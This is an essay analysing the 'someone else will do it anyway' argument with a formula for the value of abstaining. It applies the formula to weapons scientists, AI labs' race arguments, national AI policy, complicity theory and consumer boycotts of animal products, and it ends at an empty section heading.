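# When "someone else will do it anyway" is a good argument: AI use, AI labs and national policy

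## The argument and the quantities that decide it

People often defend doing something harmful or risky by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. The economists Bartling and Özdemir (2023) call this the "replacement excuse" in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in English in 1975, starts with the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Politicians, including Tony Blair in 2002, have defended arms exports the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said of his own work, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", in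 an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He called this "the normal excuse" and said he still regretted the work.

### Two claims of fact and a moral step

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If I abstain, another party will act.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if I had acted.
3. So I have no reason to abstain.

Abstention here means that a user, worker, company or state does not do the act in question. A replacement is the act another party does because the first abstained.

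The first two lines are factual claims, which evidence about markets, jobs and rivals can support or refute. The conclusion is a moral claim, and it follows only if we add a premise that people seldom state, that the only possible reason to abstain is that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Someone who thinks a person should not take part in a wrong, whatever others do, can accept both factual claims and still reject the conclusion.

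That is roughly the position in *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, an essay on the philosophy website Butterflies and Wheels. It imagines a group of young men who meet an old man walking alone. One of them is set on robbing him and can't be talked out of it. If one of the others robs the old man instead, he is plainly still to blame, even though the robbery would have happened anyway. Glover takes the other side. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his essay, he argues that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, though acts that seem to make none often have effects that people overlook. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) describes the problem such cases raise for any theory that judges acts by their consequences. One person's cut in carbon emissions may achieve nothing unless others join in, and such a theory then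 seems to offer no guidance.

The website essay goes further, claiming that even a consequentialist cannot use the excuse, because an act with a bad consequence is wrong, "period". This is too quick, because it ignores what would have happened without the act. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, treats the consequences of a decision as the difference between what happens when a person makes it and what would have happened otherwise. On that reading, the weapons scientist is responsible for what his presence changes in the laboratory, which may be much less than everything the laboratory makes but may also be more than he thinks. Glover points out that "someone else will" does not by itself show that the total consequences of taking the job are no worse than those of refusing it, so line 2 needs separate evidence.

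In what follows, the argument "holds" when abstaining would leave the outcome no better. Whether the act is then permissible is a separate question.

### A user, a lab and a government

The programmer Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, thinks that AI is doing tremendous harm, and asks whether it is enough to become an "AI vegan", a person who refuses to use it. Cecile answers that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". This resembles the replacement excuse, but Glover separates "someone else will do it" from "one person changes nothing", and a would-be boycotter mostly faces the second, since refusing can look pointless even if nobody takes the abstainer's place. Cecile also allows that refusing might help, and denies only that it will work as a remedy, so someone can agree with Cecile and still think line 2 is false.

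Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lab's version in January 2026. If one company does not build powerful AI, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote, others "will do so nearly as fast". He was making two claims, that a replacement would appear and that it would appear soon. (Later that year he joined the calls for a slowdown, while still rejecting a halt.)

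US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's version of the argument in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on why the United States cannot pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### The value of abstaining

All three speakers are comparing a world in which a party acts with one in which it abstains. The party's own act does harm h. If the party abstains, it avoids that harm, but others may supply some share of what it withheld. This share is the replacement rate, ρ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Full replacement would do harm h′, so replacement at rate ρ does harm ρh′. To a first approximation, abstaining therefore reduces total harm by h − ρh′.

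Three corrections remain. The replacement may come later than the original act would have, and the delay may be worth something (D). Other parties may change their conduct in ways that go beyond filling the gap (R, positive when the change is for the better). And the party that abstains gives up whatever good the act would have done (K). The value of abstaining is therefore

V = h − ρh′ + D + R − K

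and the argument holds when V is zero or less. At exactly zero it is an excuse, since acting and abstaining come to the same. Below zero it becomes something stronger, because abstaining would make matters worse and the party has a positive reason to act.

Each term raises its own question, and Glover's scientist can serve as the example for most of them.

- h: how much harm does the party's own act add? For the scientist this is what his work contributes to the weapons, over and above what his colleagues would manage without anyone in his post.
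- ρ: how much of the withheld act do others supply? With a single job ρ is the chance that the laboratory fills it, and with things that come in amounts, such as arms shipments, it is a fraction.
- h′: would the replacement do more harm or less? Glover imagines a scientist who takes the job meaning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, in which case a keen replacement would do more harm than he does.
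- D: how long is the lag, the time between when the first party would have acted and when the replacement does, and what is that time good for? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it to make the models safer, would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.
- R: what else do other parties do differently? Glover thinks that a refusal on principle may slightly improve the moral climate among scientists, and he gives the name "spirals" to effects of this sort that feed on themselves, as when people desert a currency because others are deserting it.
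- K: what good does the party give up, net of the good it could do instead? A scientist with a large family and no other offers gives up a good deal, while one who could move to useful research may give up nothing, and K can even be negative.

Todd's thesis describes a simpler formula, the Simple Analysis, which compares a person only with their hypothetical replacement. This is equivalent to setting ρ to 1 and dropping the last three terms, so that V = h − h′. Todd rejects it because a replacement usually leaves a gap elsewhere, which somebody else then fills.

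### With numbers

Suppose an act does 100 units of harm, others would supply nine-tenths of it, the replacement is exactly as harmful as the original, and D, R and K are zero. Then V = 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10. Abstaining prevents a tenth of the harm, or ten lives if the units are lives, even though someone else will almost certainly do it.

If the replacement is more careless, with h′ = 130, V becomes 100 − 117 = −17, so abstaining does harm even though the replacement rate is unchanged. If the careless replacement also takes time to start, and that delay is worth 20, V rises to +3.

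| Case | h | ρ | h′ | D | R | K | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful replacement | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| More harmful replacement | 100 | 0.9 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −17 |
| More harmful, but later | 100 | 0.9 | 130 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Certain but more careful replacement | 100 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Half replaced, but a valuable act | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −10 |

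A speaker who says "someone else will" has estimated only ρ, the replacement rate. In the first three rows ρ is 0.9, yet the verdict changes twice. In the fourth row ρ is 1, the maximum, and the argument fails by a wide margin. In the last row half of the act would never happen without the party, but the argument still holds because of the good that would be lost.

Rearranging the formula shows that the argument holds when the replacement rate ρ is at least (h + D + R − K) / h′. If the replacement is equally harmful and D, R and K are zero, this threshold is 1, so the argument works only if others fully replace the withheld act. Raising h′ to 130 lowers the threshold to about 0.77, and adding the delay raises it to about 0.92, just above the 0.9 in the example. If the replacement is no worse than the original, the delay has any value, and R and K are still zero, the threshold exceeds 1 and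 the argument fails at any replacement rate. When people dispute whether a replacement is 90 or 99 percent likely, that probability is in many cases the least important number.

The terms are still hard to measure. They have to go on one scale, and it is not obvious how to weigh a scientist's salary against somebody else's death. The formula is mainly useful for identifying which term a speaker relies on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the idea behind Anthropic was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. This is a claim that V is negative, and it depends much more on h′ and R than on ρ, because the reasoning is that other developers would be less careful and would lose an example that pushes them to adopt safer practices. In the same essay he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which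 moves R in the opposite direction.

### Rivals and thresholds

The sign of R depends on how rivals respond to one another. Economists call two parties' efforts strategic substitutes if one does more when the other does less. For instance, when one oil producer cuts output and the price rises, another finds it worthwhile to pump more. Efforts are strategic complements if one party does less when the other does less, as with two shops that advertise heavily only to keep up with each other. The reaction slope, s, is the amount by which a rival changes its effort when the first party changes its own by one unit.

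Suppose a lab cuts its effort by 10 units. If s = −0.4 (substitutes), the rival adds 4 units, which replace part of the lab's effort, so ρ is 0.4. If s = +0.4 (complements), the rival also cuts 4 units. Nothing replaces the lab's effort, so ρ is 0, and the rival's cut counts in R as an additional gain. If s is below −1, the rival adds more than the lab cut, and the excess counts in R as a loss.

The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" depends on competitors' efforts being substitutes, so that when one does less, others do more. People who describe AI development as a race usually assume that these efforts are complements, with each competitor speeding up because the others do. A lab that says its rivals speed up whenever it does cannot also assume that they would speed up if it slowed down without explaining why their response would change direction.

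Bessent's remark fits neither pattern. If China will not pause whatever the United States does, the slope is zero, because China is continuing its own programme rather than replacing American work. The harm of the American programme is then only what it adds to the Chinese one, and the case against a pause depends mainly on K, the lead that a pause would give up. Bessent made this point when he added that if China were to pull ahead, "then nothing else matters".

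Some outcomes depend on a threshold. In Glover's example of an election, a candidate whose opponent has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. An actor is pivotal when its own choice decides whether the outcome happens, so a voter is pivotal only if their vote makes or breaks a tie. Hardly anyone knows in advance whether they will be pivotal, so h has to be an expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of being pivotal to a harm of 100,000 units gives an h of 100, as in the table. Other harms grow gradually, with no threshold. In another of Glover's examples, leaving an electric heater on during a power shortage might lengthen a whole community's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which makes h tiny but still greater than zero, even though nobody is pivotal.

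The person who estimates these numbers is usually the one who wants to act. Butterflies and Wheels observes that people mostly use the excuse when they have something to gain from the act or something to lose by refusing. The economists Danzer and Holzmann found experimentally that excuses for selfish consumption shaped participants' beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is. Consumers have to rely on that belief when they estimate how likely someone else is to take their place.

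## Whether an act that makes no difference can still be wrong

Suppose someone estimates every term honestly and finds that V is exactly zero. Only people who think that outcomes alone can count against an act can conclude from this that the act is permissible.

Glover is close to being one of them, and he saw how much this could excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, he points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, an overseer at Bergen-Belsen or a torturer for the South African police. If "someone else will" defends the weapons scientist, it seems to defend them too. Hardly anyone would take this defence seriously from a torturer, but someone who judges acts by their consequences has trouble saying what is wrong with it.

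### Small effects and no effects

Glover first deals with a related argument, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each stealing one of the 100 villagers' bowls of 100 beans. A week later the bandits return, now with scruples. Since nobody notices the loss of a single bean, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each still takes a full lunch's worth of beans, and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm. Glover concludes that we must count tiny harms as fractions of a noticeable one, not as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

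The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he named such pairs of cases "Glover Pairs" and held that the two raids are equally wrong, although taking a whole bowl from one person may show a worse character. A writer in the New Statesman, however, wonders whether a torturer who turns one victim's dial from zero to 1,000 really acts no worse than one who turns up each of 1,000 victims' dials by one notch.

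A contribution whose benefit is split among many people can still matter, but only up to a threshold. In Parfit's example, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man one extra drop, and those drops count. But once the cart is full, any further pint overflows and helps nobody.

The argument about divisibility corrects people who underestimate h, but it has no bearing on ρ, so it doesn't answer the replacement excuse. Suppose each of the hundred bandits has another bandit behind him who will take the beans if he doesn't. Each original bandit's h is still one lunch, but ρ is 1 and V is zero.

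Asking "what if everyone did that?" also doesn't help much. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how we describe "that". The result would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons, but it would be the same as now if every biologist took such a job only when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. Once the description includes everything that affects the outcome, asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about one person's act. Leaving those facts out can lead to dangerous decisions. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and be destroyed.

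### Side effects

Glover's main reply to the scientist is that V is seldom zero once we count side effects. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research when he joins it. If he takes the job for subtle utilitarian reasons and goes on campaigning against such work, he will look like a hypocrite and persuade nobody. If he takes it intending to work slowly, he has to keep up a lie for years, and he may become less honest in the rest of his life. Spirals, such as when votes for a small party attract more votes, can have larger effects than any of these, though Glover admits that nobody can say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow.

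All of these belong in R or K. Ordinary judgement also seems to count effects that pass through other people. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still to those who know they can.

People may invent side effects to support the conclusion they want. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this complaint about utilitarians in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, which pairs his criticism of the theory with J. J. C. Smart's defence of it. He wrote that some of the effects utilitarians cite are so implausible that nobody would accept them if they did not lead to the respectable answer. His example is the idea that one lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth.

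Glover thinks that when side effects do not justify the conventional judgment that an act is wrong, we should accept that it is not wrong. His last conclusion is that it may sometimes be better not to publicize this.

### George and the keener rival

Williams's own example, which Glover was partly answering, is a chemist called George. He has just finished his doctorate, his health is poor and he cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal. The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because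 the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

V is well below zero here because the replacement would do more harm than George (h′ is larger than h) and George's family would lose a good deal (K is positive). A utilitarian therefore has to say that George *should* take the job, not just that he may. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he objects even more to the way utilitarians reach it.

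Williams argues against what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether I or somebody else brings an outcome about, and I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. Williams replies that the rival's research may be an outcome of George's refusal, but George does not make him do it. The rival has projects of his own. And if George has to drop his opposition to these weapons whenever a keener chemist applies, then what George does with his life depends on the keener chemist's projects. This is the integrity objection, where integrity means the connection between a person's actions and the convictions he acts on. Williams thinks utilitarianism cannot make sense of that connection.

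Consequentialists usually reply that George is keeping his hands clean while others suffer for it. Williams considers this charge in a second case, where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one. He answers that calling Jim squeamish for refusing would sway only someone who already treats his own horror as just an unpleasant feeling, but Jim is horrified because he thinks killing the man would be wrong.

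Glover is not persuaded, because people often discount their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may think about what medicine gains from them and decide that the first reaction was excessive. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the feeling. Glover also suspects that we confuse judging acts with judging people. We admire Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world but not through him, and so we come to think that whoever follows his rule acts rightly. If Jim says that he simply can't bring himself to shoot, he shows a good trait that has too strong a hold on him. We admire him less if he cites an article by Bernard Williams and says he must protect his integrity, even though shooting would save nineteen lives.

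I think this is a strong reply about Jim and a fairly strong one about George, but it works only when V is negative. When V is zero, nobody is worse off if George refuses. The consequentialist then has no objection to his refusing, and the two sides disagree only about whether accepting would be wrong.

### What people do together

Parfit (1984) at first tried to condemn such acts while still judging them by their consequences. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man shortens Parfit's life, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody harmed him. The two men harmed him together,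 because he would have lived if both had held their fire.

Replacement is slightly different, since only one person acts while the other is ready to. But the outcomes have the same pattern, because the weapon goes unbuilt only if the scientist and his replacement both refuse. One refusal isn't enough to stop it from being built.

Knowing that the group is acting wrongly is not much help to a member deciding what to do. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumes there is an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, raises the prior question of what puts an act in the harmful set, if not the difference it makes. This question is awkward in the weapons scientist's case, because his group would have to include a rival who never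 got the job and has so far done nothing.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the gunmen act wrongly together but that neither acts wrongly individually, at least in terms of objective rightness, which is what would be right if a person knew all the facts. He distinguished this from subjective rightness, which depends on what a person has reason to believe. Suppose floodwater is about to reach ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, with each shaft equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third, even though one of the others would certainly save one more life. Subjective rightness should guide action and blame, and V concerns subjective rightness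 because it is an expected value.

The gunmen do not get off lightly on this view. Parfit goes through the possibilities:

- If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill, and each acted wrongly.
- If they agreed on it beforehand, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because neither would have fired without the other's promise.
- If they made no agreement but there is the slightest chance that the other will hold back, each ought to hold back too. It can do no harm and it might save a life.
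- If each is certain that the other will shoot, Parfit looks to their motives, which may still deserve blame.

The third case is the important one for replacement, and it agrees with the formula. If the harm is equal and there are no other terms, V is positive whenever replacement is less than certain.

That changes if abstaining has a downside, so that a party that holds back alone makes things slightly worse, even though it would still be best if they all held back. Parfit calls this Regan's Case, after the philosopher Donald Regan. Each party may be doing the best it can given what the others do, yet together they do worse than they could have. Each then needs a reason to expect the others to change too.

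### Taking part

Lawyers have also had to deal with cases like the two gunmen. Under a standard test of causation, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that act. Taken literally, this means neither man caused the death. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, accept that the test fails here unless we also ask whether each act was sufficient to cause the harm. They would treat it as murder when a person acts intending to shorten a life and fails only because something else causes the death.

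In a harder case, which is closer to replacement, one man poisons the water bottle of a traveller who is about to cross a desert. Another man punctures the bottle, and the traveller dies of thirst. The puncture made little difference to the traveller, since the poison would have killed him anyway, and Parfit doubts that the second man killed him. If the second man had punctured the bottle to save the traveller from the poison, we would say that he had tried to save the traveller's life, and Parfit thinks that a bad motive cannot turn the same act into a killing.

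The philosopher Christopher Kutz avoids these puzzles by dropping the requirement that a person make a difference. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that we grow up assuming we are accountable for a harm only if we made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. But in a large group, every member may have made no difference and had no such control. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which about 8,000 airmen took part and no single crewman changed the result. He holds each airman accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

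On this view, the scientist who works in the laboratory clearly belongs to the group, while the rival who was turned down does not. The view is less clear about someone who joins in order to slow the work down. As an alternative to Kutz's account, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* traces complicity to a person's professional role, which may depend on the principles of the organisation that employs them. George's private reluctance would probably do little to excuse him on that account.

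However, a person can be complicit without acting wrongly overall. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree and as something other considerations can outweigh. Aid workers who feed refugees in a camp run by killers also help the killers, but may still be right to stay. Similarly, George could be complicit in the weapons research and still be right to take the job.

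Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, uses replaceability as a reason against acting. Many defence lawyers can expect that if they refuse a client, someone just as capable will take the case. Talbot argues that it is then wrong for them to defend people who ought to be punished, even if the client's right to a defence outweighs any rights that the defence infringes. The reasons for taking the case become very weak because the client will get a defence anyway, but he thinks the reasons against taking it weaken much less.

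The first half of this is plainly right, though people who use the replacement excuse tend to forget it. If others would do the harm, they may well do the good too, and any good they would do should not count in K. The second half is harder to accept. If the only reason against defending a guilty client is that he may go free, a replacement weakens that reason just as much. Talbot's asymmetry seems to need a reason against taking part in itself. His conclusion also holds only up to a point, because if enough lawyers acted on it, the remaining ones would no longer be replaceable.

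### Justified, excused or less to blame

People who say "someone else would have done it" may be making any of three claims. A *justification* says that the act was permissible in the circumstances. An *excuse*, in the strict sense that philosophers and lawyers use, admits that the act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame, for instance because someone threatened or deceived them. A plea for *reduced blame* admits both the wrong and some of the blame. Amodei offers a justification when he says that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI. Hinton, who spoke of "the normal excuse" and still regretted his work, seems to be claiming less than a justification.

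The argument is weak as an excuse in the strict sense, because a rival waiting for the job does not force the scientist to take it or mislead him about what the laboratory makes. If being replaceable does not justify what he does, it can at most reduce the blame.

Motive can matter here even when V is the same. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), separate what a person is blameworthy *for* from how blameworthy they are. On the first, they argue roughly that you are blameworthy for an outcome when it happened because you cared too little about what makes it worse than an alternative. That gives us a reason to distinguish George, who agonises over the offer, from a chemist who never thinks about the victims.

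Ordinary people seem to hold someone less responsible for an outcome, but still partly responsible, when another person could have taken their place. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024, *Cognition*) reports three experiments with 100 participants each. Half of the participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship always got built. Participants saw who had helped and how many others in each trade could have stepped in, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. The other half rated gears in a machine, with spare gears as the replacements.

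The researchers' model predicts that responsibility falls as the chance of finding a replacement rises. If there are n possible replacements and each would agree with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is also a way of estimating ρ for a single job. Three replacements who would each agree with probability 0.75 give a chance of 0.98, and three with probability 0.25 give 0.58.

In the first experiment, each trade had between zero and three replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as replacements were added, and the first replacement lowered them most. In the fitted model, responsibility is about 88 for a craftsperson nobody could replace and about 60 for one who was certain to be replaced. The second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. Craftspeople with four readily available replacements averaged 63.3 and those with four busy ones 69.5, so participants considered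 the replacements' availability as well as their number. The third experiment also varied how busy the helper had been, and replaceability again lowered the ratings. Not everyone reasoned this way. In the first experiment, a model that ignores replacements better fit the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople.

These ratings measure how much a person caused a good outcome, so they may not carry over to blame for a weapon. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern, and cite an experiment on killing mice for money that seems to fit. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) report that they did not assign participants to craftspeople or gears at random, although they had first said they did. This weakens comparisons between the two groups but not the evidence for the effect of replacements within each.

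### Who can accept the argument

Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, accept the argument. If V is zero, the act is permissible. They have to concede that the torturer's act is permissible too, provided that an equally cruel replacement is certain and there are no side effects, though they can still think badly of anyone who would want the job. They also have to concede that when V is below zero, the act is a duty, so that George must take the laboratory job.

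On Kutz's view, or under a flat prohibition on making such weapons, the scientist has something to answer for even when V is zero. Anyone who also calls the act wrong must accept that a wrong act may leave nobody worse off. If they still call it wrong when V is negative, they must also accept that refusing will sometimes leave other people worse off. Those who favour prohibitions also need a principle for deciding which acts to prohibit, a point Glover presses. Defenders of Parfit's 1984 view reject the argument too, but they still have to explain who belongs to the group and what each member should do.

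Williams's view is harder to classify. His objection defends George's refusal, but it gives a chemist who has never minded chemical weapons no reason to refuse. Such a chemist is the most likely to say that somebody else would do the work anyway.

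## Individual use: how one person's refusal passes through a market

When someone stops buying a product, its price tends to fall slightly, and other people buy more without knowing that they are replacing anyone. The person who stopped usually can't picture these replacements, whereas a chemist who turns down a job can often picture who will take it. How much of the lost purchases other buyers make up depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to price changes.

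### One unit less

Suppose a person who buys one unit of a good every week stops buying it. At the old price, producers now have one unit more than buyers want, so the price falls slightly. Other buyers then buy a little more and producers make a little less, until the two changes add up to the missing unit. The share of the unit that other buyers take up is the replacement rate, ρ, and the rest is the fall in output.

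Economists measure each response by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. If a 1 percent fall in price leads producers to cut output by 2 percent, the elasticity of supply, E_S, is 2. If the same fall leads buyers to buy 1 percent more, the elasticity of demand, E_D, is 1. (Economists often write the second as a negative number, but here both are positive.)

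Let Q be the total quantity sold and x the proportion by which the price falls. Other buyers take E_D × Q × x more, producers make E_S × Q × x less, and together these equal the one unit withdrawn:

E_D × Q × x + E_S × Q × x = 1

Solving for x and putting it back into the producers' response gives

fall in output = E_S / (E_S + E_D)

ρ = E_D / (E_S + E_D)

With E_S = 2 and E_D = 1, output falls by two thirds of a unit for each unit refused, and ρ is one third. If people stop buying 300 units in a market of 10,000, the price falls by about 1 percent, other buyers take about 100 more units, and producers make about 200 fewer.

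The result does not depend on Q, the size of the market. Withdrawing one unit lowers output by as much in a market of a billion units as in a market of a thousand, though that unit is a far smaller share of the larger market.

At one extreme, producers can't change output, as with seats in a full theatre. Then E_S is zero, ρ is 1, and somebody else takes the seat. At the other extreme, producers can make any amount at the same cost, so the price hardly moves, nobody else buys more, and ρ is close to zero.

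### Estimates for food

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk made this calculation for animal products in a draft of their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. Tomasik (2009) reproduces their results in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*. The last column here adds the replacement rate they imply.

| One unit given up | Fall in total consumption | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Pound of milk | 0.56 | 0.44 |
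| Pound of beef | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pound of veal | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Pound of pork | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Pound of chicken | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Egg | 0.91 | 0.09 |

When one person gives up milk, other people drink nearly half of it, but when one person gives up eggs, others eat less than a tenth of them. Most of the difference comes from supply. Norwood and Lusk think that farmers respond only weakly to price when producing beef and milk, and more strongly when producing pork, chicken and eggs. ρ is well below 1 in all of these markets, so "someone else will eat it" is true of at most 44 percent of the food that a person gives up.

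These rates also depend on how long producers have had to respond. If one shopper leaves a chicken on the shelf, someone else will probably buy it, and a farmer who has bred a cow has to wait most of a year for the calf. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, argue that supply is much more elastic over a longer period, roughly six months to a year for chickens, because farmers can leave the business. Most farmers absorb a fall in price and carry on, but the least profitable lose their contracts, switch to something else or sell their land. McMullen and Halteman conclude that output eventually falls by close to one chicken for each chicken not bought, though they admit that nobody has accurate long-run estimates for each industry.

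People who give up a product usually buy something else instead. Animal Charity Evaluators used Lusk's work to estimate the effect of newspaper coverage of Proposition 2, a Californian ballot measure on cages for farm animals. In its example, one more story in the San Francisco Chronicle lowered weekly demand for conventional eggs by about 4,700, but raised demand for cage-free eggs by about 2,100 and organic eggs by about 1,400. Total demand therefore fell by only about 1,200 eggs a week, which matters to someone who objects to all egg farming rather than just to cages.

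### When supply comes in lumps

The formula assumes that output can change by any small amount, but butchers order chickens in batches. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, supposes that the butcher reorders after selling some number T, perhaps 25. One purchase in every T then triggers an order for T more chickens, and the rest change nothing. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase triggers the order has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more suffers. This is true whatever the size of T. If farms adjust output only in lots of 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing it by 1,000 units is still an expected change of one unit.

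Kagan also gives a general version. Suppose n people each do something, with a total benefit to the group of g, and one of them, nobody knows who, triggers a harm of B. Each act then has an expected value of g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the total benefit. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross, who also defend vegetarianism on the basis of its consequences, make much the same argument.

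Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that 1 in T is the right probability only for someone who knows nothing about how far sales are from the next trigger. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers and the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them. If customers ever bought more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each purchase leads to about one more shirt being printed. But a customer who knows Richard's business knows that sales have never come near 18,000, so buying a shirt has almost no expected effect on how many he prints.

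Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food. Ranchers get through bad markets by feeding their herds less, and those who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one purchase did move the price of cattle by a cent, they would raise nearly the same number. He calls these sources of slack "buffers" and argues that their size doesn't matter, as long as we can be sure they exist.

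McMullen and Halteman answer that a buffer can work in two ways, and neither helps the shopper. If a warehouse has to run down before anyone restocks it, the warehouse amounts to a large T. If some share of meat always goes to waste, it does so whether or not the shopper buys a chicken. Either way, the shopper doesn't learn how close the next trigger is. They have nothing like the polls and past results available to a voter in a safe state.

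They also point out that an unsold chicken stays in the shop's stock and reduces a later order, whereas nobody can carry a vote over to the next election. Budolfson had ruled out such a carryover in Richard's case by supposing that the shirts fall apart after a month.

McMullen and Halteman estimate T for poultry. An average large grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, T is about 900. Each purchase then has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by 900 birds.

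Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that buffers push the thresholds further apart without removing them. He adds that slightly lower profits may discourage people from investing in cattle years later, an effect that Budolfson's description of ranchers leaves out. Hedden also notes that a purchase can be wrong even if it has much less than the average effect. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase that adds only about 0.01 chickens in expectation may do more harm than good.

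Budolfson is right that nobody can establish the 1 in T figure without looking at the particular market, and his critics accept this. His critics have the better case on chickens, because farms compete on thin margins and shoppers know almost nothing about where the thresholds are. Hedden allows one exception. The expected effect of a purchase can be close to zero if a producer plans its output so that demand will stay well away from the next threshold, as Richard seems to. A few large companies might be able to plan this way, but thousands of independent farmers can't.

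A buffer can also make a whole group's effort useless. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past Budolfson's buffers. If that is more people than will ever join, the group wastes its effort, just as each member does. If enough people could join, a member can be less sure of being far from a threshold.

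Julia Nefsky's reply to Kagan concerns a different kind of case, in which there may be no trigger. Kagan discusses a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. He argues that some switch must still make a difference that matters. Nefsky objects that this dismisses the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Hedden answers that two levels of pain can differ even when the victim can't tell them apart. If every level were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false.

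Nefsky also doubts that expected value helps with ordinary cases. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she holds that a person in such a case has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. An extremely small chance is no problem if the possible difference is large enough. A tiny difference is a problem only if tiny harms count for nothing, and Glover's example of the bandits and the beans gives us good reason to think they do count.

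### Computing time

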